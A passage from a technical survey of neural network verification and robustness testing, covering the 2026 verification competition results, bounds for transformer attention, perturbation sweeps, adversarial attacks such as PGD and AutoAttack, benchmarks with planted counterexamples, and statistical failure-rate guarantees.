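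| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 36 of 45 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16 is a standard convolutional image classifier. Some of its 18 properties allow only one pixel to change. The filters in its first layer are three pixels wide, so a change to one pixel reaches at most 9 of the 50,176 positions in that layer. The neurons at the other positions keep their values and need no relaxation. α,β-CROWN also proved the properties in which every pixel can change, so the single-pixel cases do not explain the whole result. A small enough radius can also reduce the number of neurons that need relaxation,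 by leaving most of them stable. VGG-16 also had a longer time limit, an average of 20 minutes per problem, compared with 100 seconds for the vision transformers. Vibecheck proved 16 of the 18 properties, and two other tools proved 15 each.

α,β-CROWN's developers, who proposed the vision transformer benchmark, kept its networks shallow and narrow so that verifiers would have a chance of solving its problems. The transformers have two or three layers, and each pixel value can change by up to 1/255. The residual networks have at least 30 times as many parameters and the same number of inputs, but α,β-CROWN solved a larger share of their problems. Architecture may not be the only reason, because the residual networks were trained using CROWN bounds, whereas the transformers were trained mainly on adversarial examples.

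On the transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, far more than any other tool. False proofs would have been hard to detect, because the benchmark's designers had removed almost every image with a known counterexample. ACT also decided only 49 of the 200 problems on the CIFAR-100 residual networks and gave some wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score on the transformers is weak evidence that all 200 properties hold.

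### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on the regular track's 3,373 problems, which came from 24 benchmarks. Each team chose one of three rented machines of equal cost. One had 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and the other two had GPUs with 16 GB and 24 GB of memory. Ten teams chose the machine with the 24 GB GPU. Whoever proposed a benchmark chose its time limits, which were as short as 20 seconds per problem for a set of sentence classifiers.

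A tool's score on a benchmark was its points as a percentage of the best tool's points, so each benchmark had equal weight however many problems it contained. The best tool therefore scored 100 even if it left many problems undecided. On the certifiably trained networks, α,β-CROWN scored 100 by deciding 38 of 60 problems.

| Place | Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
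|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

The same three tools came first, second and third in a smaller extended track of 245 problems.

α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. That figure is high partly because 1,080 of the problems involve sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN decided them all. Of the 209 problems it failed to decide correctly, 77 came from the vision transformers. They account for 6% of the problems and 37% of the failures.

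Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple to find out how many problems a basic method can solve. It proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982, but this gap exaggerates the value of branch and bound because SuperSimple decided nothing on eight benchmarks. On the other 16, α,β-CROWN proved 1,607 properties, and SuperSimple proved about a third as many. SuperSimple came much closer on counterexamples, finding 1,007 to α,β-CROWN's 1,087. A simple attack therefore finds most of the counterexamples that the best tool finds, but most of the proofs need more than one round of bounding. SuperSimple also ran on the machine without a GPU, which may have reduced the number of properties it proved. On a malware-classification benchmark, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved, so that benchmark is no longer useful for telling advanced verifiers from simple ones.

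Vibecheck came second although it was only two months old. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines linear bounds, zonotopes, slope optimisation, mixed integer programming and a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver. In the regular track, it decided 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN and gave no wrong answers. Bak's earlier verifier, nnenum, first published in 2021, came eleventh. Bak helped to organise the competition and proposed or co-proposed three of the benchmarks, but Vibecheck also did well on benchmarks that others had proposed.

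### How selection and tuning affect the results

Benchmark designers usually leave out problems that are too easy. For the CIFAR-100 networks, α,β-CROWN's developers removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, which helps explain why SuperSimple proved nothing there. They kept problems with known counterexamples, about 18% of those remaining, to catch unsound tools. For the vision transformers, they removed images that were easy to verify and images on which an attack with 1,000 restarts had found a counterexample.

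The share of benchmark problems that a tool decides can therefore differ greatly from the share it would decide on a full test set. On the certifiably trained networks, α,β-CROWN decided 63% of the 60 selected problems, but about 95% of all the test images when given a longer time limit.

An engineer who runs a verifier on an unfamiliar network with default settings may get worse results than these tables suggest, because the teams know the benchmarks in advance and supply their own settings. In the 2025 competition, participants fixed these settings before the organisers released the final test sets, so the tools faced new problems of a familiar kind (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). NNV's developers adapt their method to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning.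 Seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came from α,β-CROWN's developers, one of them in collaboration with researchers at Northeastern University. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector. Its attention layers let each token draw on information from the others. From each token's vector, an attention layer computes three more by fixed linear maps: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then gives every pair of tokens a score:

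score(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns token i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The layer's output for token i is the sum of all the value vectors, multiplied by these weights.

An ordinary layer multiplies numbers that depend on the input by fixed weights, but attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. This happens when queries multiply keys and again when the softmax weights multiply the values. With 20 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, computing the scores alone in one layer takes 20 × 20 × 512 = 204,800 products, and each needs a relaxation.

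Take the product xy with x and y in [−1, 1]. The McCormick inequalities give two linear lower bounds, −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. Each has a minimum of −3 on the square, although xy is never below −1. The larger of the two is a much better bound, but it is not linear, so a method like CROWN cannot propagate it directly. An earlier verifier for transformers, CROWN-BaF, always uses −x − y − 1. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to combine the two. They write the larger bound as

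(−x − y − 1) + ReLU(2x + 2y)

and replace the ReLU with its lower line, which has a slope α between 0 and 1. The result is

xy ≥ (2α − 1)(x + y) − 1

Slopes of 0 and 1 give the original bounds. A slope of 0.5 gives xy ≥ −1, which is the exact minimum. The verifier can set each slope by CROWN's usual rule or optimise all the slopes with gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs.

Softmax adds a different problem, because every weight depends on every score. Suppose a token attends to three tokens and e raised to each score lies between 1 and 2. Each weight is then between 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 0.2 and 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. If the rest of the network multiplies the three weights by 0, 1 and 2 and adds the results, treating the ranges separately gives a lower bound of 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6. The output cannot be this low, because the second and third weights would both have to be 0.2, and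 with the first at most 0.5, the three would add up to at most 0.9 instead of 1.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, show how to find the exact minimum. The sum is a weighted average of the multipliers 0, 1 and 2. Raising a token's score lowers the average if its multiplier is below the average and raises it if the multiplier is above. At the minimum, the tokens with the smallest multipliers can therefore take their highest scores and the rest their lowest. The verifier sorts the multipliers and tries each possible dividing point:

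| Tokens at their highest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| none | (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1 |
| the one with multiplier 0 | (0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 0.75 |
| those with multipliers 0 and 1 | (0 + 2 + 2)/5 = 0.8 |
| all three | (0 + 2 + 4)/6 = 1 |

The exact minimum is 0.75. For K tokens, there are K + 1 candidates to check instead of the 2ᴷ combinations of highest and lowest scores. No sound method can give a tighter bound using only the multipliers and the separate score ranges; it would need more information, such as how the scores vary together. Zonotopes record some of these relationships but handle softmax imprecisely. In *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) note that existing versions of a more expressive variant take exponential time, and propose optimisation methods to avoid this.

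Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested their method on small image classifiers with one attention layer. The gains were largest when the classifier only had to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart. With 16 image patches and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, their method certified 77.8% of correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. With all ten digits, the certified share rose from 0.1% to 1.2% at the same radius. On more complete transformer blocks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.02 rose from 5.6% to 14.0%, while standard accuracy was 70.8%.

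On selected small models, the method took less than 0.1 seconds per problem, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for α-CROWN and more than four minutes for branch and bound. In one comparison, it certified 62.5% of the problems, while branch and bound certified 50.0% with a limit of ten minutes per problem. α-CROWN did better than the method on one model with a skip connection.

Even with the exact softmax bound, the share of problems certified falls as sequences get longer. In an experiment on synthetic attention problems, it fell from 18.0% with four tokens to 5.3% with eight, 0.7% with 16, and zero with 32 or more. For some of these problems, an attack either found no counterexample or reached a margin far from the certified bound, so loose bounds may explain at least part of the fall.

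### Certificates for language models

Liu and colleagues applied their product bounds to ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact pretrained language model with four layers and vectors of 312 numbers. For each of 140 problems per model, they searched for the largest ℓ1 radius at which they could certify that changing one word's vector would not change the model's answer. An ℓ1 radius limits the total size of the changes to the numbers in the vector.

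The advantage of optimised slopes over CROWN-BaF grew with depth. With one layer the radii were similar, but with six layers the optimised slopes gave radii up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT the best improvement was about 2.7 times. These are the largest gains on individual problems, and typical gains were smaller. The optimised slopes did worse than CROWN-BaF on only one problem. The fixed rule for choosing slopes was less reliable and gave smaller radii in several cases.

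TinyBERT is therefore a pretrained language model with a nontrivial deterministic certificate, though the certificate covers a change to only one word's vector. Excluding word vectors, the six-layer classifiers have roughly twice as many weights in their layers as TinyBERT. Neither is necessarily the largest language model certified so far. In September 2026, NeuralSAT's developers proposed ZonoGPT, a method intended for large GPT models. For models the size of current chatbots, Rezazadeh and Davoodi describe other kinds of assurance, including statistical guarantees, filters with certified behaviour and monitors that check a system while it runs, none of which bounds the worst-case output of the transformer itself.

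A certificate for word vectors can also cover few or no word replacements. A language model stores one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and almost all the points in a ball around one of them correspond to no token. If "good" has the vector (0, 0), "great" has (0.4, 0.3) and "fine" has (0.8, 0.5), an ℓ1 certificate of radius 1 around "good" covers "great", at a distance of 0.7, but not "fine", at 1.3. With a radius of 0.5, the certificate would cover neither word, although it would still hold for infinitely many vectors. To use the certificate for a claim about synonyms, someone has to list the synonyms and check that all their vectors lie inside the ball.

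Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, cite synonym substitution as one reason to seek formal certificates of robustness and fairness. If only one word can change, a verifier may be unnecessary, because the allowed replacements are finite and running the model on all of them can prove robustness. Bounds become useful when several words can change at once. If ten words have five synonyms each, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions of the sentence. A verifier can enclose each word's possible vectors in a box and bound the model's output on all the boxes together. A positive bound proves robustness for every version, but the boxes also contain vectors that match no allowed word, which loosens the bound.

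The competition's sentence classifiers are another case where results about vectors may not carry over to text. Their designers altered sentences by changing characters or words and by paraphrasing them with a language model. They used another language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each version into a vector, which they reduced to 30 numbers. The verifier checks only the small classifier that receives these vectors, over the smallest box that contains the vectors for all versions of a sentence. A proof covers every version that the designers generated, but a new paraphrase might have a vector outside the box. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 problems, but each is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that Sentence-BERT would map to it.

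## What perturbation sweeps and attacks can show

Many networks in use are too large or complicated for the verifiers described so far. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes an exception for fields such as avionics, where engineers deliberately keep networks small. Testing avoids this limit because it only requires running the system on altered inputs and checking its answers.

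### Perturbation sweeps

A perturbation sweep applies chosen kinds of change, such as noise, blur or shifts of a few pixels for an image classifier, at chosen strengths and records the accuracy for each combination. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses a sweep called CIFAR-10-C. It contains the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under each of 15 corruptions, such as fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths. A full run needs 750,000 predictions. The resulting 15-by-5 table of accuracies shows which corruptions do the most harm and how quickly accuracy falls as they get stronger.

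For language models, the changes might be typos, stray punctuation or rewording. The strength of a rewording is harder to control than that of a blur. *perturber* (2026), a tool for altering text without changing its meaning, can translate a question into another language and back. More distant languages change the wording more, so the choice of language sets the strength.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied a wide range of such changes to standard test questions. To check that the correct answers had not changed, they used a language model as a judge and had people label a sample of the riskier changes. The altered questions kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the eight models lost to the worst change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

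| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding with spaces, quotation marks or newlines | Added context | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Each condition was run only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The figures for paraphrasing may be low because the models cope well with rewording, or because the language model that wrote the paraphrases made the questions easier.

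Accuracy did not always fall smoothly as perturbations grew stronger. On two large open-weight models, it declined fairly steadily as the number of typos rose. Extra spaces and newlines did little harm however many were added, while quotation marks caused sharp drops once there were many. Pairs of perturbations cut the accuracy of one small model, Qwen3-8B, by up to about 45%, far more than any single one did, and their order mattered. A sweep that tried each perturbation separately would not have revealed these effects.

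Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, found much smaller effects in French. They dropped apostrophes, removed accents or added keyboard typos, altering 5% to 10% of the words at the higher strength. The six models they tested lost 0.63 to 1.79 points of accuracy. Part of the difference is due to scoring, since they averaged over all three kinds of edit, while Romanou and colleagues reported the worst in each group. An average can also hide individual failures. On one mathematics question, removing one more accent changed a model's answer from right to wrong.

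### Projected gradient descent

An attack searches for failures instead of trying a fixed list of changes. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the margin changes as each input coordinate increases. For an ℓ∞ region, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the region.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at that point.
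3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. If a coordinate has left the region, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Stop if the margin is zero or less. Otherwise return to step 2, and after a set number of steps start again from a new random point.

With step size η, steps 2 to 4 amount to

x ← clip(x − η·sign(∇f(x)))

where clip is the projection.

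PGD finds the minimum margin on the three-neuron network from the earlier sections. At (0.2, 0.7) the margin is 1.0, and it falls if x₁ rises or x₂ falls. One step of size 0.25 leads to (0.45, 0.45), where the margin reaches its true minimum of 0.5. But PGD does not prove that this is the minimum. On another network it might stop at a local minimum, where the margin is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest in the region.

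The lowest margin that an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, because an actual input has that margin. A verifier gives a lower bound. For the three-neuron network, the lowest margin PGD found is 0.5 and the best CROWN bound is −0.5, so the true minimum lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and may or may not be positive.

### AutoAttack

A badly chosen step size or too few steps can make PGD fail and a weak network look robust. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, removes most of these choices by running four attacks with fixed settings:

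- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that reduces its own step size when progress stalls. It uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, in place of the margin.
- APGD-DLR does the same with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores.
- FAB looks for the counterexample closest to the original input.
- Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It needs no gradient.

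An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

The second loss is included because the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish. For two classes and a margin m, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to m is −1/(1 + eᵐ). Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 does not change its answers, but it raises a margin of 0.5 to 500, where the slope is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. An attack that follows this loss then has no direction to move in, although the network is no more robust.

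Researchers do not always run the full suite. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB as too weak to matter and tests only a quarter of the images. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

### The case for testing

A sweep needs no access to a model's weights, so Romanou and colleagues could test commercial models such as GPT-5. It can also test a whole system, including the camera and the software that resizes the image, whereas a certificate for the network does not cover errors in those parts. Of the attacks, Square Attack needs only the network's scores, while PGD also needs the gradient.

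Tests can also use changes that occur in practice, many of which lie far outside the usual input regions. Moving a black-and-white drawing sideways by one pixel turns some pixels from black to white, which changes their values by 1. The shifted drawing is therefore outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around the original, even though a person would hardly notice the difference.

When a test finds a failure, the result is conclusive. An engineer can rerun the input, look for the cause and add similar cases to the training data. Finding failures often takes little compute. In the 2026 verification competition, a simple attack found most of the counterexamples that the best verifier found.

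### A failure that common tests miss

A test that finds no failure leaves open what happens at the inputs it did not try. The following network has ten inputs, each in [−1, 1], and one neuron:

f(x) = 1 − 100·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − … − x₁₀ − 9)

This example uses weights chosen to hide a failure from common tests, not weights learned in training. At the centre of the region, where every input is 0, the margin is 1. The alternating sum x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − … − x₁₀ reaches 10 when the odd-numbered inputs are 1 and the even-numbered inputs are −1. The ReLU then outputs 1, and the margin is −99.

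A sweep that shifts all the inputs equally never finds this. If every input equals t, the terms cancel, so the sum is 0 and the margin is 1 for every t. Changing the inputs one at a time also misses it, because if even one input stays at 0, the sum is at most 9, the ReLU outputs 0 and the margin is still 1.

Random testing does little better. A point fails if its sum is at least 9.01. Let dᵢ be the distance between input i and its worst value, so that the sum is 10 − (d₁ + … + d₁₀). The point then fails if the ten distances add up to at most 0.99. Each distance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, so the probability of failure is

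0.99¹⁰ / (10! × 2¹⁰) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 2.4 in 10 billion. A fast computer could try that many points on a network this small. With 20 inputs and a threshold of 19 in place of 9, only about one point in 3 × 10²⁴ fails. Random tests could support a claim that failures are rare, but not a claim that there are none.

The gradient is zero wherever the sum is below 9, so PGD never moves from a starting point there, no matter how many steps it runs. Only about 2.7 in 10 billion random points have a sum above 9. With 1,000 random starts, the chance that at least one has a sum above 9 is about one in 3.7 million.

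Interval arithmetic finds the minimum immediately. The ReLU's input lies between −10 − 9 = −19 and 10 − 9 = 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1, and the margin lies between −99 and 1. The bound of −99 might be loose, so it doesn't refute the property by itself. But the calculation also identifies the network input that would attain this bound, and running the network on that input gives a margin of −99, which refutes the property.

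The construction both favours interval arithmetic and handicaps the tests. The bound is exact because there is only one neuron and each input appears once. On the three-neuron network, interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −1.5 when the true minimum was 0.5. Testing all 1,024 corners of the region would also have found the failure, but the region around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, too many to test.

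### Failures hidden by training

Zhou and colleagues showed in SoundnessBench that a network can be trained so that even much stronger attacks miss its failures. They trained 26 small networks on random data with 10 to 75 input features and two classes. For each network, they picked ten data points and planted a counterexample near the edge of the region around each one.

The training loss had two parts. One pushed the network to misclassify the planted points by only a small margin, because more confident mistakes were easier for attacks to find. The other was adversarial training, which removed the counterexamples that attacks could find. Training on the latest attack points alone tended to undo earlier fixes, so Zhou and colleagues kept the points from the last 300 rounds. In a trial with one of the architectures, they kept only the latest points, and none of the planted counterexamples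 stayed hidden.

They then attacked every region with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps from each, or up to 5 million gradient computations per region. Both attacks missed the same 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples.

For two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues also estimated how far the planted points were from the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. The average distance was 0.00026 in regions of radius 0.5 and 0.00073 in regions of radius 0.2. A search can therefore test inputs very close to such a point and find only correct answers.

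Attack results alone could not have distinguished these 206 regions, which contain planted counterexamples, from robust ones, because the attacks also found nothing in the benchmark's 260 regions without a planted counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved that an average of 75% of the regions without a planted counterexample were robust on the fully connected networks with four hidden layers.

Zhou and colleagues trained the networks in SoundnessBench to hide failures this well, so the benchmark does not show how often this happens with ordinary training. It is mainly meant to catch unsound verifiers. Any verifier that reports one of the 206 false properties as proved must contain an error, and the benchmark exposed one in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

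The error concerned average pooling, a layer that slides a window across an image and outputs the average at each position. auto_LiRPA calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. If it moves by less, successive windows overlap and one number affects several averages. In those cases, the library returned invalid bounds without warning. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN "proved" all nine false properties when it split neurons and six when it split the input region. auto_LiRPA's developers used the test cases to fix the bug. The benchmark also revealed false proofs by a 2023 version of Marabou.

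### Defences that stronger attacks broke

Better attacks have often defeated image classifiers that researchers had announced as robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on depriving attacks of a useful gradient, for example by rounding the input or adding randomness. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

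One attack technique handles steps such as rounding, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack runs the real network forwards, but when it computes the gradient it replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation, such as leaving the number unchanged. This gives the search a direction to follow.

Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence. These tests were often too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though the developers of those defences had already tried adaptive attacks.

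RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack and restricts the kinds of network it accepts. It also flags results that may be unreliable and records any lower accuracy found with another attack. On its main leaderboard, for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, several defences have close to zero accuracy under attack. One from ICLR 2020 has 93.79% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.26% under attack.

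*MeanSparse* (2024) is a more recent case of a gain that depended on the attack. Developers add an operation to a trained network that replaces values close to their average with the average itself. This removes the gradient for small changes around the average. The paper reports results under PGD with 50 steps, and RobustBench gives the other figures.

| Test on CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | Original network | With MeanSparse |
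|---|---|---|
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.36% | 78.21% |
| AutoAttack | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| Lowest accuracy under any known attack | 73.71% | 73.10% |

The last figure for MeanSparse comes from an attack that uses a substitute gradient, like the one Athalye and colleagues developed. MeanSparse seemed to add more than 1.5 points under the two standard tests, but it scored slightly below the original network under the adaptive attack. The same happened on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, where accuracy with MeanSparse fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the original network. These figures are all upper bounds on true robust accuracy, so a stronger attack could still change the order.

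The original network in the table ranks first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. As of April 2026, the leaderboard's newest entries were from 2024. Early defences were much weaker. The best-known adversarially trained network of 2018 is only 44.04% accurate under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the 98 defended networks on this leaderboard average 87.49% accuracy on unaltered images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. On unaltered images, they are about 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

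### Measured gaps between attack and proof

RobustBench lists a proved accuracy for only one of those 98 networks, a small one trained with CROWN-IBP that reaches 44.73% on unaltered images. Its accuracy falls to 32.64% under AutoAttack, and a verifier certified 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. The leaderboard doesn't show how far the top network's true robust accuracy might be below 73.71%.

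Maleki and Adibi found similarly close agreement on two small MNIST networks at a radius of 0.1. Their verifier left at most 12% of the inputs uncertified. PGD found counterexamples for 12% on one network and 10% on the other, so at most about 2% of the inputs remained undecided. The gap between verifier and attack is usually wider, and it was 72 points on the CIFAR-10 network that De Palma trained on adversarial examples.

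Comparing the lowest margin an attack finds with the true minimum shows how far the attack falls short. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 100 CIFAR-10 images and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, using an exact solver to calculate the minimum. Some solver runs reached their time limit, so not every reference value is exact. At a radius of 0.03, PGD found counterexamples for 42 images, and its lowest margins were on average 0.204 above the minimum. At a radius of 0.01, it found counterexamples for 21 images, and the average gap was 0.17.

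These gaps show that PGD is unreliable for finding the worst case. That would matter for a property such as "the margin never falls below −0.1", which PGD could fail to refute if it found an input with a margin of −0.05 but missed one below −0.1. The gaps do not measure how many failures PGD missed, because one counterexample is enough to refute a robustness claim, even if a worse one exists.

E-Globe's own search comes much closer to the minimum. It represents each unstable ReLU exactly by writing its input as z = p − q, where p and q are at least 0 and their product is 0. This makes p the ReLU's output, since p equals z when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. A general-purpose nonlinear solver then searches for the input with the lowest margin. The solver can stop at a local minimum, as PGD can, but on the same images its average gap was 0.003 at the larger radius and 0.0005 at the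 smaller one.

E-Globe's search is more precise than PGD but slower, taking up to 30 seconds on problems with fewer than about 180 unstable neurons, compared with about 0.002 seconds per image for PGD. The full verifier uses branch and bound to combine the search's upper bounds with β-CROWN's lower bounds. It can also stop once the two bounds are close enough to give the minimum margin to a chosen accuracy.

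## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

If a tester draws inputs at random and finds no failure, the result limits how often the network can fail.

### What a clean random sample shows

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from some distribution over the region, and the network gets all of them right. Let p be the failure rate, meaning the probability that a new input from the same distribution violates the property. Each sample passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability

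(1 − p)ⁿ

A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above about 3/n, fewer than 5% of runs of n tests would be clean, meaning they found no failures. After a clean run, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 95% means that, whatever the network's true rate, a run has at most a 5% chance of leading to a false statement. For 99.9% confidence, the bound rises to about 6.9/n.

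The rule works for any network that the tester can run, whatever its size or number of inputs, but it requires fresh samples. If engineers retrain a network on the failures from one run and then repeat the run with the same inputs, a clean result no longer supports the bound, because the training targeted those inputs.

The ten-input network from the previous section fails only near one corner of its region. After a million clean samples, the rule gives an upper bound of 3 in a million on its failure rate. The bound is correct, since the actual rate is about 2.4 in 10 billion, but the margin at the worst corner is still −99. The chance that a million samples include at least one failure is about 1 in 4,100. The tester would need about 12 billion samples for a 95% chance of seeing one.

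### Why a fixed grid gives no such bound

The derivation treats every test as a random draw that fails with probability p. A sweep over a fixed grid tests the same points every time, so it can miss a large set of failures on every run. For example, a sweep for a network with one input in [−1, 1] might test −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. A network that is right only within 0.01 of each of these values would always pass, even though it is wrong on 95% of the interval.

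Adding more points does not turn a grid into a random sample. With the same five values for each input, the grid for the ten-input network has 5¹⁰ points, or nearly 10 million. The network's alternating sum never exceeds 8 on this grid, so the network passes at every point.

A sweep can still support a narrower statistical claim. If the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10-C are a random sample of the images of interest, the accuracy measured under one type of fog at one strength is a fair estimate of the accuracy on new images under the same fog. The estimate does not cover strengths between the five in the sweep.

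SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 verification competition, uses this kind of testing to issue verdicts. It runs the network on points from a Sobol sequence, which covers a box more evenly than random points do, and then uses optimisers to push the outputs towards their extremes. If the range of outputs found contains no violation, it reports the property as proved. But because every output found comes from an actual input, the true range is at least as wide and may include a violation. The tool's own description in the competition report calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". On the ten-input network, SobolBox would report a false proof if its search found only margins of 1.

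Ladner and colleagues credit SobolBox with deciding 559 problems. It found counterexamples for 355 and reported the other 204 properties as proved. They also list two incorrect results, but these were not necessarily false proofs, because the category includes missing counterexamples. The low number of incorrect results is weak evidence that the 204 properties hold, because the organisers detect false proofs mainly when another tool finds a counterexample.

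### When the inputs come from somewhere else

The 3/n rule applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. If no input is more than k times as likely in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most k times as high, so the bound becomes 3k/n.

Suppose that in deployment the ten-input network's odd-numbered inputs are always positive and its even-numbered ones always negative, but otherwise uniform. Each combination of inputs that can occur is then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as in the test, and the failure rate rises by the same factor, to about 2.5 in 10 million. If instead every input lies within 0.2 of its worst value, about 48% of combinations fail, but k is 10 billion and the bound is useless.

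A low failure rate under random sampling offers no protection against an adversary who knows the network, because the adversary can choose the worst perturbation and succeed every time.

### Estimating very rare failures

Plain sampling needs billions of runs to find a one-in-a-billion failure. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method called multilevel splitting, which approaches such failures in stages:

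1. Draw N inputs from the chosen distribution and compute each one's margin.
2. Set a level so that 10% of the inputs have margins at or below it.
3. Discard the other 90% and copy the survivors until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would raise its margin above the level. This spreads the copies out.
5. Return to step 2 with the new inputs, and stop when the level reaches zero.

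Each full round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, and the last round multiplies it by the share of inputs that fail. An estimated failure rate of 2.4 in 10 billion therefore takes nine full rounds and a last round in which 24% of inputs fail. If the network never fails, the level never reaches zero, so the program stops when the estimate falls below a chosen cut-off and returns an estimate of zero.

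Webb and colleagues tested the method on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the properties were false. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172, while plain sampling found none for eight of them, even with ten billion samples per property. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Both methods estimated a failure probability of zero for all 328 true properties. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, and its estimates there agreed with those from plain sampling when failures were common enough to compare the two.

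The failure rate can show changes in robustness that a yes-or-no verdict does not. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST classifier during certified training for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Its failure rate at radius 0.2 fell throughout training, but at radius 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 passes through the data.

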